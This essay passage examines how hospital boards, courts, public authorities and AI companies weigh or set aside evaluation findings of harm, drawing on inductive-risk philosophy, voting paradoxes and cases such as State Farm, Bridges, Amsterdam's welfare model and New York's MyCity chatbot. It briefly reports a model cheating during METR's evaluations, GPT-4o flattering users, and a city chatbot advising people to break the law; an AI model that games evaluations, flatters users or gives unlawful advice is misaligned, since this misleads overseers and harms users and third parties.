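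The university team would have faced this problem before anyone agreed on its figures. If the tool were no worse for minority patients than the nurses, a sample of 100 records would still contain 20 or more misses about one time in ten. Many researchers report an effect only if chance would produce such a result less than one time in 20. By that standard, the team would say it had no good evidence that the tool had made things worse for minority patients. By a standard of one in five, it would say it did have good evidence. A stricter standard makes the team less likely to blame the tool wrongly but more likely to leave a real harm to patients unreported. Choosing a standard therefore means judging which mistake is worse, which is not a statistical question.

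Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses but should assign them probabilities for other people to act on. A doctor about to vaccinate a child against polio needs to be surer that the vaccine contains no active virus than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey, so no single verdict from the scientist could suit both.

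The earlier hospital calculation worked the way Jeffrey wanted. Given the evaluators' alarm, the chance of harm was 47%, and the board compared this with its own threshold of 20%. A board with more at stake could have used the same 47% with a lower threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, and thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 47% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 47%. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis, and he seems to be right. But evaluators usually have to make yes-or-no choices about their data before they can calculate any probability.

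In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas examined research on the pollutant dioxin in which pathologists had looked at the same slides of rat livers in different years and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides, and routinely calling them healthy makes dioxin look safer. AI evaluators make similar choices. METR's estimates of GPT‑5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

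In Douglas's view, values may affect how much evidence a claim needs, but may not replace it. An evaluator who cares a great deal about missed illnesses may report a problem on less evidence, but may not count a correct answer as a miss.

The Council conceded much of this in the Red Book, acknowledging that assessors have to bridge gaps in the evidence and that their choices may involve policy as well as science. It still advised against moving the assessors to a separate organisation, because they need to communicate with decision-makers and the benefits of separation were uncertain. It wanted agencies to adopt common guidelines for these choices in advance, explain in writing which choices they had made, and have independent scientists review the major assessments.

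That is a good answer to Rudner and Douglas, although it gives up the idea that experts can supply only facts. METR published all three of its estimates, so readers who disagree with its scoring can see how much the scoring affects the result. The university team could do the same by recounting the misses under a stricter and a looser definition of serious illness. If the count changed only from 17 to 23, the board could stop arguing about the definition.

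### Harm to users, third parties and minorities

How much these disagreements matter depends on who bears the harm. On Estlund's account, an elected majority might have the authority to ban a flattering chatbot, even for adults who know about the flattery and want it anyway. Mill would object to the ban, but only if users' agreement to the flattery is "free, voluntary, and undeceived", so a company can't rely on that agreement while keeping the finding secret. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison without violating anyone's liberty, because no buyer could want to be unaware of the danger.

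Mill opposed a ban on alcohol, but he thought the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified restrictions on them that would otherwise be wrong. A company that earns more when people can't stop talking to its chatbot is in a similar position. Dividing the work between experts and users is hard in this case, because many users would deny that comforting flattery is a harm. Experts can measure how flattery changes people's judgement of a quarrel, but users may not mind the change.

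Users' approval can't replace the consent of third parties, but the public may still accept some risks on their behalf. It accepts the risks of road traffic through laws that apply to everyone, and most people at risk from cars also benefit from them. The innocent people in the Police National Database are in a worse position, because the risk of a false match falls mainly on them while the benefit is spread across the public. If their rights carry great weight but can be outweighed, catching a violent offender might justify some false matches. To judge that, the police would first have to know roughly how many offenders the lower threshold catches, and they have never established this.

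Harm to a minority raises the question of whether to add up gains and losses across people. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr distinguished the risk to society from the risk to individuals. On the individual view, each further day that the same person is disabled counts as worse than the day before, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. Starr thought that democracies use a mixture of the two views, while autocracies and armies rely too much on the societal one.

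The choice of scale makes a large difference in the hospital. If one in ten of the extra misses is fatal, the tool causes one extra death a year among 4,000 minority patients. That is 250 per million, more than twice the limit Starr proposed for nuclear power. Divided among all 40,000 patients, the same death comes to 25 per million, well below his limit. If the board also subtracts the deaths the tool prevents in the majority group, the result is a net reduction in deaths across the hospital.

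Some philosophers reject this kind of adding up. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares the complaints of single individuals, however many people share them. Here those complaints are equally strong, although one might expect the comparison to favour the minority patients. The tool raises each minority patient's yearly chance of a missed serious illness by 1 in 400 and lowers each majority patient's chance by the same amount.

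The nurse's second look would take at most 267 hours of nursing time a year, at four minutes each for up to 4,000 patients. That is 24 seconds per patient if the department spread the time over everyone. If the second look caught only ten of the 40 misses, minority patients would be no worse off than before the tool arrived, and majority patients would keep their gain. A majority patient's complaint about 24 seconds is much weaker than a minority patient's complaint about an avoidable missed illness. With such a quick remedy available, nearly all of these theories imply that the staff majority can't justify keeping the tool unchanged, whatever equality law would require. Without one, the choice would be much harder, and reasonable people could go on disagreeing about it.

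### How a vote can make a finding disappear

A board can vote against acting on a finding of harm even when most members accept the finding and most, though not necessarily the same members, think such a harm should be decisive. Suppose the hospital's board has three members, and each votes to withdraw the tool only if they believe both that it causes the harm and that such a harm is reason enough to withdraw it.

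| | Does the tool cause the harm? | Should such a harm stop the tool? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Withdraw |
| Member B | Yes | No | Keep |
| Member C | No | Yes | Keep |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Keep |

The board votes two to one to keep the tool, although two members accept the finding and two think such a harm would be reason enough to drop it. The chair can't truthfully announce that the board rejected the finding, or that it considered the harm tolerable, because only one member holds each view.

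Larger groups have the same problem. If 120 of the 200 staff accepted the finding, 120 thought such a harm was enough reason to withdraw the tool, and the two opinions were unrelated, only about 72 would hold both opinions and so want to withdraw it.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit considered voting rules that work for every consistent combination of individual opinions, treat all members alike and treat all questions alike. They proved that no such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgements on connected questions like these. A group therefore has to give up one of these conditions. For example, it can vote only on the premises, which are the first two questions in the table, and accept whatever conclusion follows, or it can vote only on the conclusion.

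If the board votes on the premises, it withdraws the tool and can give reasons that a majority supports. Voting on the premises may also detect harm more often. Suppose the tool is harmful, both questions have right answers, and each of the three members has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right. The board then withdraws the tool 61% of the time if it votes on the premises, and 49% of the time if it votes on the conclusion. But voting on the premises also produces more false alarms. If the tool is harmless but such a harm would be decisive, it leads to withdrawal 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion. These figures also assume that the second question has a right answer, which is debatable because it is a value judgement.

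This method faces stronger objections. It can commit a board to a decision that most of its members oppose, as it does here. It also tempts members to lie. If B expects the board to reject the tool, B can save it by voting that it causes no harm. The board would then be on record as rejecting a finding that two of its three members believed. The method also gives power to whoever drafts the questions, because splitting a decision into different premises can change the result.

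Voting on the conclusion avoids these problems. Members don't need to misstate their beliefs, and the majority gets the decision it wants. But outsiders and future boards learn nothing about the finding. If a second supplier offers a tool with the same fault next year, the board has no record of whether it considers such harm acceptable. A board could instead record its votes on both premises and on the decision, and explain any conflict between them. This would keep the finding on record, though it wouldn't remove the inconsistency.

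If Jeffrey is right, some of these conflicts may not be real. C might have voted "no" on the first question because the evidence fell short of proof, but thought there was a 40% chance that the tool was harmful. With a threshold of 20%, C should then vote to withdraw the tool, and the conflict disappears. Before the vote, the chair should therefore ask members how likely they think the harm is, not just whether they believe in it.

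### Would anyone choose the present system now?

People may also defend a system just because they already have it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord cite a survey of California electricity customers who were offered various combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with a reliable supply and 58% of those with frequent power cuts preferred the combination they already had. It is unlikely that both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

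Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse, the test is to ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would make things better. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present value is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The match threshold of the police software is this kind of quantity. Forces that object to a higher threshold should say whether they would like a lower one. If they wouldn't, they must think the present setting best balances lost leads against false matches. It might, but the forces haven't shown that it does.

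The hospital can only have the tool or not have it, so there is no change in the opposite direction to consider. Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the double reversal test, for cases that are harder to judge. In their example, a chemical in the water threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, so people receive a treatment that raises it by the same amount. When the chemical later disappears, intelligence will rise unless somebody intervenes. Anyone who opposed raising intelligence in the first place but would now let it rise should ask themselves why their two answers differ.

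The hospital can use the same idea. Suppose a computer failure switches the tool off for a year, and the nurses get used to working without it. Engineers then repair it, and the staff must decide whether to switch it back on, knowing that this would mean ten more misses in the minority group and 90 fewer in the majority. Staff who would leave it off have probably been defending a habit, while those who would switch it on have passed the test. Even so, the second group has still voted to put other people at risk.

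Bostrom and Ord acknowledge good reasons to prefer the status quo. Change has costs, an untried alternative may bring unknown risks, and people may have made plans or received promises that depend on the status quo. The nurses may also have lost some of their skill at sorting patients since the tool arrived, so withdrawing it might not restore the old rate of 15 misses in 100. A failed test therefore means only that the defenders have to give a reason.

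The reversal test also applies to the critics. Anyone who wants the tool withdrawn because of ten extra misses should explain why returning to 90 extra misses in the majority group is acceptable. They might answer that introducing a new harm is worse than leaving an old one in place. Many people share that moral view, and the test doesn't refute it.

### Requiring every group to agree

If a majority can't be trusted with a minority's safety, the hospital could require every group to agree. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies this rule for AI systems. Each stakeholder has a minimum standard and answers only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The institution may choose one option or a *lottery*, a random mixture of options. For example, a company could send 90% of requests to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a more robust one.

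A mixture of options can succeed when each option alone fails. In one example, three stakeholders score three options from 0 to 1, and a mixture uses the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

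No option by itself is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but the mixture is. Sometimes no mixture is acceptable either. For example, if two stakeholders prefer different options and each insists on getting their favourite at least 60% of the time, no mixture of the two can satisfy both. Choo and colleagues give methods that either find an acceptable mixture or prove that none exists. If none exists, they think the institution should stop looking for a compromise among the existing options and design a better option, for example by adding a safeguard.

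The hospital example shows why this advice is useful and how much the outcome depends on the baseline for the minimum standards. Suppose each group cares only about its own misses. If both groups demand at least the safety they have now, the majority vetoes withdrawal and the unchanged tool stays. If both demand at least the safety they had before the tool, the minority vetoes the unchanged tool. If each group demands the better of the two, no mixture of using and not using the tool will satisfy both, because the majority would want it used all the time and the minority would never want it used. Both groups can agree to keep the tool if a second look is added that catches enough of the misses.

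Choo and colleagues observe that institutions commonly judge a proposal against the system already in use. A unanimity rule that does this lets every group veto change, including groups that benefit from harm to others. Majority rule doesn't favour the status quo in this way. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie.

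Requiring unanimity also rewards stubbornness, since a group can set an unreasonable minimum and block a system that would help everyone else, or demand a concession for its agreement. The institution could disregard unreasonable standards, as Estlund disregards some points of view, but then somebody has to decide which ones are unreasonable. Reaching unanimity is also slow. Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions has to grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so the hospital would have to consult representatives rather than 40,000 patients. Their model also assumes that people judge a lottery by its average result, but a good average may be little comfort to the patient who gets the worse option.

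The rule therefore works best for a small number of groups that face a serious and avoidable harm. It can force the institution to look for a remedy that a satisfied majority has no reason to request. In ordinary disagreements about convenience, it would give too much power to whoever likes the current system.

### Who belongs to the majority?

Whether a majority accepts the harm depends on who may vote, so somebody has to decide that first. Among the hospital's staff, 80% want to keep the tool. If the patients voted according to their own risk of a missed illness, 90% would keep it. If only the patients it puts at greater risk voted, all of them would reject it. None of these majorities shows which group should vote.

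National opinion surveys seem to avoid the problem by sampling the whole public. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. About seven in ten thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety. An institution that overrides a finding because "people want the product" should take such results seriously, since the public includes many people who don't use the product.

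But these answers don't show what people would accept in a particular case. Testing is easy to support as a general policy, before anyone has lost anything because of a test. The same person might sincerely tell an interviewer that safety comes first and then, just as sincerely, protest when a company withdraws their favourite chatbot.

Surveys on police facial recognition come closer to a real dispute. *Facial recognition in policing* (2026) summarises research that the ICO published in 2025. People knew that the police used the technology and supported its use, as long as it was accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy, and clearly benefited society. The police therefore can't treat this support as consent to the biased software in the Police National Database.

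People might still support the software if they knew about both the false matches and the lost leads. A better survey could describe the two thresholds, give the number of false matches and useful leads at each, and ask which people prefer. The police would first have to count the useful leads. The researchers would also have to interview enough Black and Asian people to report their answers separately, because the majority's answers would largely determine the average in an ordinary national sample.

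## What must a public authority do before it sets a finding aside?

A public authority can't set a finding aside just because most people would accept the risk. Courts can examine how it reached its decision, and three judgments show what they look for. An American agency had dropped a car safety rule that it once expected to save thousands of lives. The European Union had banned a feed additive that its own experts didn't consider an immediate danger. A Welsh police force had used facial recognition without finding out whether it was biased.

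### Seat belts that drivers could unhook

Too few Americans wore seat belts in the 1960s and 1970s, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) turned to *passive restraints*, which protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers could use airbags or automatic belts attached to the door. In 1977 the agency estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year, and the government ordered carmakers to phase them in from the 1982 model year.

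Officials had worried about public resistance for years. An earlier rule had let carmakers install an *ignition interlock*, which stopped a car from starting until the seat belts were fastened. The interlock was so unpopular that Congress banned it in 1974. Two years later the transportation secretary suspended the passive restraint requirement because he expected people to resist it too, but his successor restored it.

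In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA withdrew the requirement. It had expected carmakers to install airbags in 60% of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency said it couldn't reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use, so it couldn't justify a cost of about $1 billion. It also feared that an expensive rule with little effect would turn people against safety measures in general. Insurance companies challenged the withdrawal in court.

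The Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), the justices explained what that means. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Its decision normally fails if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
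- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it
- gave an explanation too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion

All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags, or belts that drivers couldn't detach. The agency's statement did not contain one sentence about requiring airbags alone. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons against airbags in court, including the public's likely reaction, but the Court refused to consider them because the agency hadn't given them itself.

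The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. In three groups of cars already sold with automatic belts, between 70% and 84% of people used them, compared with 31% to 34% for ordinary belts. NHTSA discounted these figures because the buyers were unusual and devices such as the interlock had discouraged them from detaching the belts. The Court left that judgement to the agency, although belt use was still 70% in the one group where General Motors had removed the interlock. But the majority thought NHTSA had missed the obvious point that an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so it would protect people who merely forget their belts. "Substantial uncertainty" may justify dropping a rule, but an agency can't just recite the phrase. It has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it didn't look for more.

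Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, made the best case for letting the public's wishes count. He linked NHTSA's change of position to the election of a president from another party, which he considered a perfectly reasonable basis for weighing the costs and benefits again. New officials may take public resistance more seriously than their predecessors did.

The majority also accepted that an agency's view of the public interest can change, but wanted a reasoned analysis of the change. NHTSA had assumed that non-detachable belts would anger people as the interlock had, although, unlike the interlock, they don't stop a car from starting. It also hadn't discussed a survey in which 38% of people said they would welcome automatic belts and another 25% would tolerate them. So an agency may count unpopularity against a safety measure, but it needs evidence that people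 dislike that particular measure.

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering anyone to install airbags. NHTSA could have withdrawn the requirement again if it gave better reasons. Instead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the transportation secretary adopted a new standard that required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in beginning in September 1986.

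*State Farm* remains the leading American case on the duty to give reasons. Bolinder (2026) stresses that courts should leave even an unwise decision alone if the agency has explained it and connected it to the law's purpose. But they should first check that the agency had legal authority to make it. An essay in The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) urges the Supreme Court to keep applying a strong version of the duty.

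### An antibiotic and the experts who found no immediate risk

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, withdrew its authorisation of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect humans. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case, Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin.

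Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, challenged the EU's ban on the additive before the Court of First Instance in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). Spanish associations of pig and cattle farmers, whose members used the additive, supported Pfizer. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed the evidence from Denmark, which had already banned virginiamycin, and found that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health there.

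The court held that the Council didn't have to follow the committee. The committee's members had scientific legitimacy, but no democratic mandate or political responsibility for the result. This is close to Estlund's argument that knowing best doesn't give someone authority over others. But an institution that rejects an expert opinion must explain why by comparing its findings with those in the opinion, and its reasons must be at least as scientific as the opinion.

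The Council passed this test because it had relied on much of the committee's analysis while rejecting its conclusion, and it could point to reports by other expert bodies. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, as UNEP notes in its summary of the case. On complex scientific questions, the court steps in only if an institution has made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion.

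Like the Red Book, the judges separated assessing a risk from deciding how much of it to accept, which they regarded as a political decision. So an EU institution needs scientific reasons to discount a finding, but may let political reasons outweigh it.

The Council had set aside a *reassuring* finding in order to be careful. The precautionary principle supported it, because EU institutions may act under that principle against a serious risk before the science is settled, as long as the risk is more than hypothetical. An institution that set aside an alarming finding in order to keep a product would need equally good reasons, and it couldn't use this principle to support them. The court's president also gave little weight to Pfizer's commercial losses when he refused the company's request to suspend the ban during the case. The Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) gives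 his reason, which was that economic interests can't outweigh the need to protect public health.

### The police force that never checked

South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras on vans or poles scanned passers-by and compared them with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people. If the software suggested a match, an officer compared the pictures before anybody approached the person. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of them of people it had no interest in. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had scanned him twice, once in a shopping street just before Christmas. He challenged the use of the software on grounds of privacy, data protection and equality.

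The equality argument matters most here. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equal opportunity. Parliament first introduced this kind of duty for race in 2000, after the inquiry into the murder of the Black teenager Stephen Lawrence found institutional racism. A lower court had ruled against Bridges because nobody had shown that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that this reasoning was backwards. The duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking information it ought to have, so the authority must take reasonable steps to find out whether the software is biased.

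The force's answers included a review of 290 alerts by one of its officers, who saw no bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% concerned people he classed as "white north European", so only about three concerned anyone else. The court pointed out that he didn't know who had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. If everyone else made up 5% of the passers-by, white people were more than three times as likely as the others to be wrongly flagged, but if everyone else made up 0.5%, they were about three times as likely as white people to be wrongly flagged. The force couldn't know the true share because it deleted nearly all the data immediately to protect people's privacy. The officer's figures for men and women were less reassuring, since 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. Many of the false alerts for women were matches to two women on the watchlist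 whose faces resembled many others.

The supplier said that it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups, but it kept the details secret for commercial reasons. The judges found the secrecy understandable but said that a public authority can't delegate its equality duty to a supplier. They also rejected the argument that it was enough for officers to check every match. People make mistakes in recognising faces too, and the force couldn't learn from the check whether its software was biased. The force called its use of the software a trial, but the court said that finding out about bias is, if anything, even more important before or during a trial.

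Bridges won on this point and on parts of his privacy and data protection case. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, and the parties agreed that no further remedy was necessary. The court did not find that the software was biased. The duty covers only how an authority reaches its decision. Once the authority has rigorously considered the effects on equality, it may decide how much weight to give them. So the police chiefs who lowered the threshold of the national database in 2024 did not necessarily break the law by accepting more bias, but each force still had to properly consider the effects.

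### What the hospital's board would have to write

These three judgments bind different authorities, but if the hospital were public and its board kept the triage tool, publishing only the sentence "We considered the evaluation" would not be enough under any of them.

Under *State Farm*, the board would have to say why it rejected the nurse's second look, an alternative as obvious as the airbag was in that case. Under *Pfizer*, it couldn't dismiss the university's 100 records as "too few" without explaining what a sample of that size can and can't show. It could do so by stating how easily chance alone might produce 20 misses. Under *Bridges*, the board would already have fallen short a year earlier, when it introduced the tool without asking the supplier for test results by patient group.

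The board could still keep the tool. It could write that it accepts the ten extra misses a year, that it has no nurses to spare for a second look, and that the 90 misses the tool prevents matter more. A court might think this a poor decision and still let it stand. But if the board replied only that 80% of the staff like the tool, it would not have answered the finding.

Written reasons give other people something to check, although an authority can make a decision for bad reasons and then write down better ones. That certainly happens, and a sceptic might say that these duties therefore mainly create work for lawyers. But if NHTSA had not set out its argument in detail, the justices could not have seen that it had overlooked the advantage of belts that stay connected.

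The duty to justify a change can also hinder people who want to act on a finding. In *State Farm*, the Court presumed that a settled policy serves the law's purpose better than an unexplained change. An agency that wanted to replace an established rule with a safer one would therefore have to justify that change too, and an agency with few staff often finds it easier to do nothing.

### Findings that nobody commissions or publishes

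Courts differ on whether an authority must obtain evidence that doesn't exist yet. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't generally require agencies to conduct or commission their own studies. In a case about another antibiotic, decided on the same day as *Pfizer*, the EU court accepted that institutions may sometimes act without consulting a scientific committee, but only in exceptional circumstances. The British equality duty is stricter and requires an authority to acquire relevant information it lacks. But that duty covers only effects on protected groups, so it wouldn't have required South Wales Police to test the software for faults that affected everyone equally.

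A secret finding is harder for the courts to deal with, because a judge can order an authority to reconsider a report only if somebody outside the authority has learned that it exists. Bridges could sue because the police advertised their cameras on social media and on notices (which he says he didn't see). People wrongly matched in the national police database had no such notice.

Court cases are also slow. Courts took nearly two years to overturn NHTSA's decision, almost four to uphold the antibiotic ban, and more than two and a half to rule for Bridges after the first disputed scan in Cardiff. An authority could easily replace an AI system in that time.

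### The American rules for government AI

The White House has filled part of this gap for AI that federal agencies use themselves. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced a similar memo from the Biden administration. It mostly instructs agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. The memo doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from these practices.

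An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment. If the supplier won't share the code or the data, the agency must test it another way, such as by giving the system inputs and examining its outputs. This advice would have helped South Wales Police. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with existing procedures, describes the likely effects on civil rights and privacy, and plans later reassessments. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign.

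After deployment, agencies must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a human review of decisions that affect them. Where appropriate, they must also give users and the public a way to comment, and use the comments in their decisions. An agency must safely stop using a system if the system doesn't comply with the practices or the agency can't properly reduce the risk.

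An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system, but must explain in writing, based on a risk assessment, why following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The police complaint about lost leads would meet the second condition if the police could document it. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report the waiver and the evidence for it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and must certify each year that it is still justified. As far as the law allows, each agency must publish a summary of every waiver with its justification, or state that it has none.

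An agency needs one of these waivers only when it skips a practice, though, not when a practice reveals a bad result. Suppose an agency tests a system properly, finds that it makes more errors for one group, takes some steps to reduce the difference, and signs off. It needs no waiver, so it doesn't have to publish a summary. Its reasons remain in an internal assessment, and the reviewer who might have objected works for the same agency. The memo also gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by the system can't sue the agency for ignoring the memo.

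The American rule exempts pilot projects from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer has approved them. Agencies should still follow the practices where practical and, where possible, let people choose whether to take part. The British judges took nearly the opposite view of trials. The American rule has some merit, because some faults appear only in real use, and an agency that has to finish every assessment first may never discover them. But this justifies the exemption only if the agency uses the pilot to look for faults and is willing to stop it if it finds them.

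### Amsterdam stops its welfare model

Dutch authorities were known for hunting benefit fraud with biased algorithms that harmed innocent people, and Amsterdam wanted to show that it could do better. It developed Smart Check, a model that used 15 pieces of data to flag applications for social assistance for a city employee to check more closely. According to the Pulitzer Center's summary of a Dutch newspaper report, the aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. In the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms used by authorities, the city wrote that it would decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for its citizens.

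People involved with the project disagreed about it before the pilot. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, a French translation of a report by Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), says that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, was shocked to hear that an algorithm would assess every application. He thought that using it "on real people" had fundamental problems nobody could fix. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, was proud of the model and hoped it would make the process more efficient and less biased. The city also consulted the Participation Council, a citizens' panel on work and income. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the panel's input on the model's design and use as valuable.

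The first tests showed bias, so the city revised the model. By the time of the pilot, the city listed equal treatment among the model's advantages, based on its own analysis. But the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases, including one against women, remained when the city used the model on real applications. The alderman responsible decided to stop the project. Two council parties, GroenLinks and D66, first asked for a technical session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found. After that session, council members agreed on 17 April 2024 to end the project, according to Openresearch.amsterdam.

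Without the model, the city's employees choose which applications to investigate, and they may be biased too. De Koning's hope was reasonable. A city that holds a model to a standard its own staff don't meet may end up treating applicants less fairly. Still, Amsterdam had announced what the pilot was for, measured the bias during the pilot, and let elected politicians question the results before they decided.

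### New York keeps its chatbot

New York City introduced its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it encouraged people to break the law. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, the chatbot advised landlords on how to turn away tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips.

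Officials knew of the danger. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes a recorded panel discussion with Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services. Kim mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said that the government could not risk losing people's trust in this way "even one time". A founder of Nuvalence, a contractor on the chatbot, said on the same recording that in every conversation with Kim's team the question was "How do we get to yes?" The founder said they would work through concerns but not let them slow the project down.

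After the tests, Mayor Eric Adams didn't deny the findings, but he kept the chatbot running. According to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), he said he had given the whole story to his team and told them to fix the problems. He also predicted that people would come to New York to watch what the city was doing. The city changed the page's warning to describe the chatbot as "a beta product" and tell users to check its answers and not treat them as legal advice. The chatbot was still giving unlawful advice the following week.

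Adams had a reasonable argument. Developers do improve software by watching people use it, the correct information was often one click away, and a business owner who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with an imperfect answer than with none. But the city could have tested whether each repair worked by asking the same questions again, and switched off the topics the chatbot still got wrong. The warning was a weak remedy because people came to the chatbot to find out what the law allowed. It also didn't protect third parties who would never have seen it, such as a waiter whose employer believed the answer about tips or a tenant whose landlord believed the one about vouchers.

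The chatbot lasted nearly two more years. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and announced by the end of the month that he would shut it down. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he found it in the budget, at a cost of about half a million dollars. He was looking for savings to close a gap that City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) puts at $12 billion. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable", but used it mainly as an example of his predecessor's waste. Rehnquist would have regarded the election as a good reason to look at the chatbot again. But it was a poor substitute for answering the findings in 2024, because neither the voters nor the budget office had been asked whether the chatbot's advice was legal.

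## What obliges an AI company to act on a finding against its own model?

A city that keeps a faulty chatbot has to answer to voters and courts, but a company that releases a model against an evaluator's advice answers mainly to its own executives and directors, under safety rules that it wrote and can change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published such rules, and none of these rules lets an evaluator stop a release. American state laws on the most capable models mostly require companies to publish information, while the European Union can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

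The companies' rules also cover only extreme dangers. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers risks such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. A chatbot that flatters its users, as GPT-4o did, or misjudges an asthma attack falls far below these thresholds. The procedures below don't apply to such problems, which the companies address in other policies.

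### Who can overrule whom

| | OpenAI (April 2025 rules) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | No named body |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive picks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
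| What the board can do | Reverse the decision or order another course | Must approve if the argument relies heavily on rivals' risks | Not specified |
| Can a rival's conduct lower the safeguards? | Yes, under published conditions | Yes, unless one of two exceptions applies | Yes, as one factor among several |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. It can ask for more tests, recommend stronger safeguards or recommend release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who often objects to releases therefore needs the leadership's approval to serve another term. The leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster".

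The board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation is a stronger check. The Foundation says the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across all of OpenAI. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has joined it.

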